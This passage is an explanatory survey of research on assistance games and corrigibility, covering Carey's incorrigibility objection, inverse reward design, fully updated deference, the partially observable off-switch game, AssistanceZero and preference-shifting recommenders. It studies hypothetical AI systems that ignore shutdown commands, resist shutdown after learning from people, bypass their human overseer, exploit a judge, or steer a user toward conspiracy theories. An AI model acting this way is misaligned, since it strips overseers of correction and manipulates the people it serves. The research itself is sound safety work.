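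Milli and her coauthors proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been its first. A robot with the right features should follow nearly all of them, so if the share is clearly lower, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

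### Carey's objection

Carey's main criticism, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), was that the theorems assume nothing has gone wrong with the robot, although an off switch is most useful when something has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, supported the paper. A system is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

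In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that action's value as at least 2. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, and the person can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average however well they play.

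A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore it. Carey then considered several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the robot has a way to avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty version will take it.
- If they give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly.
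- If they compensate the robot for exactly the reward it loses by shutting down, the result depends on small details. The repair works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

Carey also found a gap in Milli and her coauthors' test. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on a small, separate module that programmers could verify, and thought such a system could probably fit within CIRL.

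Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Carey, though their off-switch paper listed misspecified models as a subject for future work. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave called Carey's point a real problem but added that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. This is true but doesn't fully answer Carey, since an off switch is there largely to protect against bad implementation.

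### Written reward functions as evidence

A designer's written reward function often gives a robot false certainty about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

In their example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she leaves lava out of the reward function. A robot that takes that function literally may drive straight through any lava it comes across.

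The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, M̃ the training environment and w a candidate for the weights she really wanted. The robot's belief is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the belief before seeing the written function. φ̃ is the average total of each feature the robot would collect in training if it followed w̃. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function the designer could have written, so the formula compares her choice with the alternatives.

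The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every reward function Alice could have written. The weight on lava is always multiplied by that zero, so it has no effect on the formula. Her reward function therefore leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

The robot must also plan cautiously, because maximizing the average reward would ignore the uncertainty. The researchers sampled possible weights from the robot's belief and had it choose the path that scored best when each step was judged by the least favorable weights in the sample.

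Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually infeasible, since it requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward function. One approximation uses only a sample of these functions. Another uses ordinary IRL, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behavior that the written function produces in training.

The team tested the method on simulated maps and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest tests, the robot could detect lava directly, but its written reward function gave no information about it. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, although the two sensors had always agreed in training. In both cases, the robot entered lava less often with the new method than when it followed the written reward function literally.

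In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numerical measurements instead of terrain labels and had no lava detector. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of these measurements. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because it was likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

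Cautious planning also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors expected that robots would need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer more questions. They also noted that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot's initial belief gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. This caveat is close to Carey's objection.

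The three papers fit the InterACT Lab's general approach. Dragan's 2017 overview describes orders, physical corrections, comparisons and written reward functions as different observations of the same hidden reward. Each needs its own model of how people produce it. For example, an order depends on how reliably someone chooses actions, while a written reward function also depends on which environments the designer considered.

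### Does deference last?

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors conceded in the off-switch paper that their robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn U from that source and then decide whether to act. In the earlier example, this would be worth 6, as much as waiting for a perfect person and more than waiting for anyone who sometimes errs.

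Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, made a broader version of this argument, called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that is uncertain about its goal may do best by resisting shutdown, learning all it can from people and then pursuing the goal it has inferred. If that goal is wrong, the machine's earlier uncertainty doesn't protect people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrated this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI has a reason to find out which color people like, but no reason to let them stop it.

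Russell raised three objections to the article. He rejected its claim that nobody knows how to build AI systems that play assistance games, pointing out that not all AI is an opaque learned system. He also disputed that learning preferences merely moves the problem up a level, comparing it to having an algorithm for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Finally, he argued that the original paper's reasons for the machine to let itself be switched off would still apply, because the machine would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually.

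Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences would be progress toward a machine that people never need to stop. But he thought it would not help with shutdown, because the machine would always do better to extract the information from people and then act on it than to shut down.

Russell's argument holds as long as the person knows something useful that the machine can't learn more easily in another way. After that, the machine has no reason to defer, as Milli and her coauthors' own results imply. This does little harm if the machine has learned the right preferences. But if its initial belief ruled those preferences out, more learning won't correct the error, and the machine is in much the same position as Carey's faulty robot.

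A machine may also be unable to learn the right preferences just by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves this for a person who acts as if alone. Suppose the person takes an action that is the only best one under their real goal but one of two best actions under another goal. If the machine initially assigned the two goals equal probability, the probability it assigns to the real one rises only to two-thirds, even if the person never errs. If the same actions are best under both goals, watching the person act in that situation doesn't help.

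Freedman and Gleave examined other assumptions behind the off-switch result. The original game lasts one round, so shutdown doesn't take away later chances to learn and act, as it would over several rounds. It also assumes that asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the earlier example, the robot would stop waiting for a perfect person if asking reduced the payoff by more than 4.

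### When the machine and the person see different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues at CHAI, including Russell, dropped this assumption. It found that even an AI that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may do best to bypass that person.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the AI knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

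| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best joint plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person can then also tell which kind of code the AI has by whether it asks.

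Garber and his coauthors proved that the AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asked when the person knew only the first digit of the version number, but asked about just one kind of code when the person knew the whole number. Letting the AI send one more message can also sharply reduce deference, though an AI that can report everything it sees can always defer.

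More information never lowers the average reward under the best joint plan, so bypassing the person in these examples is good for them by assumption. Garber and colleagues argued that bypassing the person may still matter, because a reward function may not capture everything people want.

Other recent work changes how the machine forms its beliefs or why it defers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has new proofs of the original results for machine-learning models that learn from a person's preferences. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop studied games with several AI agents and worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and about human rationality to ask for supervision.

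Two other designs do not rely on uncertainty about what people want. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI learns from its rewards when to ask and when to act alone. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference ranked above task performance, and proves that the agent is corrigible in one round of the partially observable game. Because deference is an objective in itself, the agent should not lose its reason to defer as it learns more about what people want.

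## How did the shared students adapt the theory to real people and larger problems?

The shared students replaced the perfectly rational human of the 2016 game with more realistic models, based first on cognitive science and later on recordings of people playing. They also found faster ways to solve the game. By 2025 they had moved from cooking tasks with a few recipes to a building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The evidence from real people is still limited, with 12, 60 and 16 participants in the three main studies. Dragan co-wrote all five main papers discussed here, and Russell co-wrote three.

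The optimal strategies in the 2016 theory assumed that the human and the robot could agree on a joint plan beforehand, and the theory's solution method worked only for tiny problems.

### Teaching without a prior agreement

Without an agreed plan, the human and the robot face an endless regress. The robot needs a belief about what the human wants, a human who hopes to teach needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) resolves this with an idea from research on human teaching, some of it by coauthor Griffiths. A teacher chooses informative examples, the learner interprets them with that in mind, and the two settle on choices and interpretations that fit each other.

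Their human is noisily rational. If the robot's current belief is b and it takes action a^R, the probability that a human with reward parameters θ takes action a^H is

P(a^H | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Q is the total reward the pair can expect after those actions, including the effect of a^H on the robot's belief. The robot uses the same formula to interpret the human's action, multiplying its old probability for each θ by P(a^H | θ). Q and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, so the algorithm solves for both together, working backward from the last step.

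In one example, a person wants soup but the robot expects salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. When the person waits on her second turn, a robot using ordinary IRL still expects salad. The new robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it helps to make soup.

Fisac and his coauthors also simulated a task with four recipes. The pair cooked the right one this often:

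| Simulated human | Ordinary IRL | Teaching human and a robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very unreliable) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so these results show what teaching could achieve if people fit the model. The two players also still need some coordination. Suppose a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colors works, but so does swapping them if both players expect the swap. People tend to match the colors, but nothing in the model makes the robot do the same.

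### A faster way to solve the game

The 2016 method was slow because the planner had to choose a complete rule for the human, with an action for every possible θ. Malik and colleagues realized that the planner could calculate her best action directly. It works backward from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a plan for the robot, it already has the robot's response to each human action. The human knows θ and sees everything else, so the planner can calculate each action's value to her and keep the best one.

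With 4 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, the planner compares 40 values for each robot plan and state of the world, instead of searching through more than a million rules. Malik and his coauthors proved that the resulting plan is still optimal. The shortcut only works if the human is fully informed, because otherwise her best action would depend on her own beliefs, and the planner couldn't find it by comparing these values.

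The same change let them drop the assumption of perfect rationality. Let σ be a plan for the robot, and let Q(s, a, σ) be the value of what follows if the human takes action a in state s, where s now includes θ. The value of the plan is then

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ π(a | Q) × Q(s, a, σ)

where the sum runs over her actions and π is the probability that she takes each one. She can be perfectly or noisily rational, or follow any other model in which her choices depend on these values.

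The old method took 395 seconds on a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, while the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the new one took only 0.3 seconds with six. The new method solved a problem with about 10¹⁰ states when combined with approximate search.

In further simulations, whether the human taught affected success more than how the robot modeled her. When she taught, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was noisy.

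It is less certain whether real people teach this way. In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with two robots, one trained on the assistance game and one on ordinary IRL. The first robot succeeded more often across all tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. However, the experimenters had told participants which robot was trained to work with a person who teaches it, which supplied some of the coordination the theory requires. Ten participants also had technical backgrounds.

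Two results from 2026 help show which assistance games are easy to solve and which are hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which a human teacher can reveal any goal in a single step, and gives an algorithm that solves them directly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that, in the general case, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible reward unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Large assistance games therefore need either special structure or methods that work well without a guarantee.

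### Learning the human model from people

The human models described so far were formulas. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI would cooperate better if it trained with a model learned from recordings of people. Both players knew the reward from the start, so the experiment was not an assistance game, but it isolated the effect of the human model.

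Many of the best game-playing systems had learned by playing against copies of themselves. This works in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In the researchers' example, an AI aims for a joint payoff of 8 because it expects its partner to make the best move, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't.

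They built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. There were five kitchens. For each, the team recorded roughly 16 games between pairs of people and used half of them to train a model that imitated human play. The other half went into a second model, which stood in for a person during tests. Three kinds of agent learned by the same basic method but with different partners:

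- copies of themselves
- a varied population of other AI agents
- the first human model

The first two kinds of agent scored very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the simulated person. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than either (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population method). The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around agents that didn't adapt to them. In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play or in a population kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

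The study suggests that even a crude imitation of real people is a better human model than one that assumes they are optimal or similar to the AI. But an inaccurate model can still do harm. A planning algorithm that relied on the first human model got stuck in loops when paired with the second. The human model may also have helped only because its randomness exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and his coauthors thought this unlikely, since training with a varied population hadn't solved the problem, but they couldn't rule it out.

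Other researchers adopted the game as a test. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reuses its human models, and *CooT* (2025) includes a new study with human players. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a failure that illustrates the original assistance problem. A person wanted to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with a varied pool of partners kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had all pursued the official score, so it never had to work out what its partner wanted.

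### AssistanceZero

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), including Russell and Dragan, scaled the idea up to a building task based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The goals are houses from a collection that people had designed. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

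PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best of many variants built about 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and his coauthors thought that PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards. They separated the two tasks by extending AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the result of every move, but an assistant doesn't know the goal or what the person will do next. They therefore trained the network to produce four things from the history of play:

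- promising actions for the assistant
- an estimate of future reward
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each possible next action by the person

The search tries out an action for the assistant, samples a response from the predicted human actions and estimates the reward from the predicted house. For example, if the network predicts a 70% chance that a wooden block belongs in an empty space, placing one there gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40%, it loses an average of 0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. The network then trains on the search results.

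With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

They also compared eight models of human behavior, using 18 recorded games played by five people. Models that only maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly and built too fast. Models that imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, finishing at most 41% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The best compromise used search to pursue the goal while staying close to the imitated behavior. It finished 75% of the house in ten minutes and predicted people's actions almost as well as the imitation models did. As in the *Overcooked* study, assistants trained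 with models that only maximized reward did worst overall.

The team then compared the assistant with two baselines modeled on the training of language models. The first learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated games, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. The second was the same model after further training to imitate an expert human helper. The results with the chosen human model were:

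| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with the imitation baseline, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation baseline 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

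The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero. The imitation baseline learned from only nine recorded games of expert help, while AssistanceZero practiced extensively in simulation and was scored against the true goal. Training this way is partly the point of the method, but it requires a simulator, a supply of realistic goals and a good human model.

### An alternative to training on human ratings

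Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

They see two main problems with RLHF. People can be fooled into approving of bad responses, which rewards deception. RLHF also usually rewards one response at a time, so a chatbot has little reason to ask a question now to help more later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person's goal is met, and the assistant gains by resolving its uncertainty about that goal.

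They propose applying this to chatbots by treating each message as a move in a game. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass, so an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still fail the tests.

The researchers proposed this but did not test it. They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF even in Minecraft, because a rater can't easily tell whether a single step to the left was helpful. A chatbot trained this way would also depend on two other models, a judge and a simulated user, and it might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes or the simulated user's unrealistic habits. The *Overcooked* results suggest that errors in the simulated user could matter a lot.

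### When the machine can change what people want

In the assistance game, θ is fixed, so the machine only has to learn it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, studied what happens when θ can change and the machine can influence the change.

In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then does nothing, Bob returns to his original state. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

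| Who judges | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 300 | −300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's reward at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and his coauthors argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective. Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob here, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that gets clicks immediately and erodes trust later.

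Judging everything by a person's initial wishes also causes problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial wishes will push him into that life and keep him there. The chatbot proposal in *AssistanceZero* could have a similar problem, because the judge would hold the assistant to a task fixed before the conversation began.

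This problem is deeper than uncertainty about θ, because the system in the example has both of Bob's exact reward functions and there is still no uniquely right objective. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the situation and using a single reward function doesn't solve it, because someone would still have to decide how that function weighs Bob's preferences in one state of mind against his preferences in the other. The obvious choice is to judge each step by Bob's state of mind at the time, but that leads the system to influence him.

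Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same rewards as the first, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes being nudged at first but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to influence Bob. No rule that considers only the rewards and the effects of each action can give both answers.

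The researchers compared eight possible objectives, and each either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. Under that rule, the system does nothing for either Bob or Diana. The examples are deliberately simple, and in some applications it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean. Still, they show that learning more about what a person wants can't always spare a machine the question of which changes in that person are acceptable.
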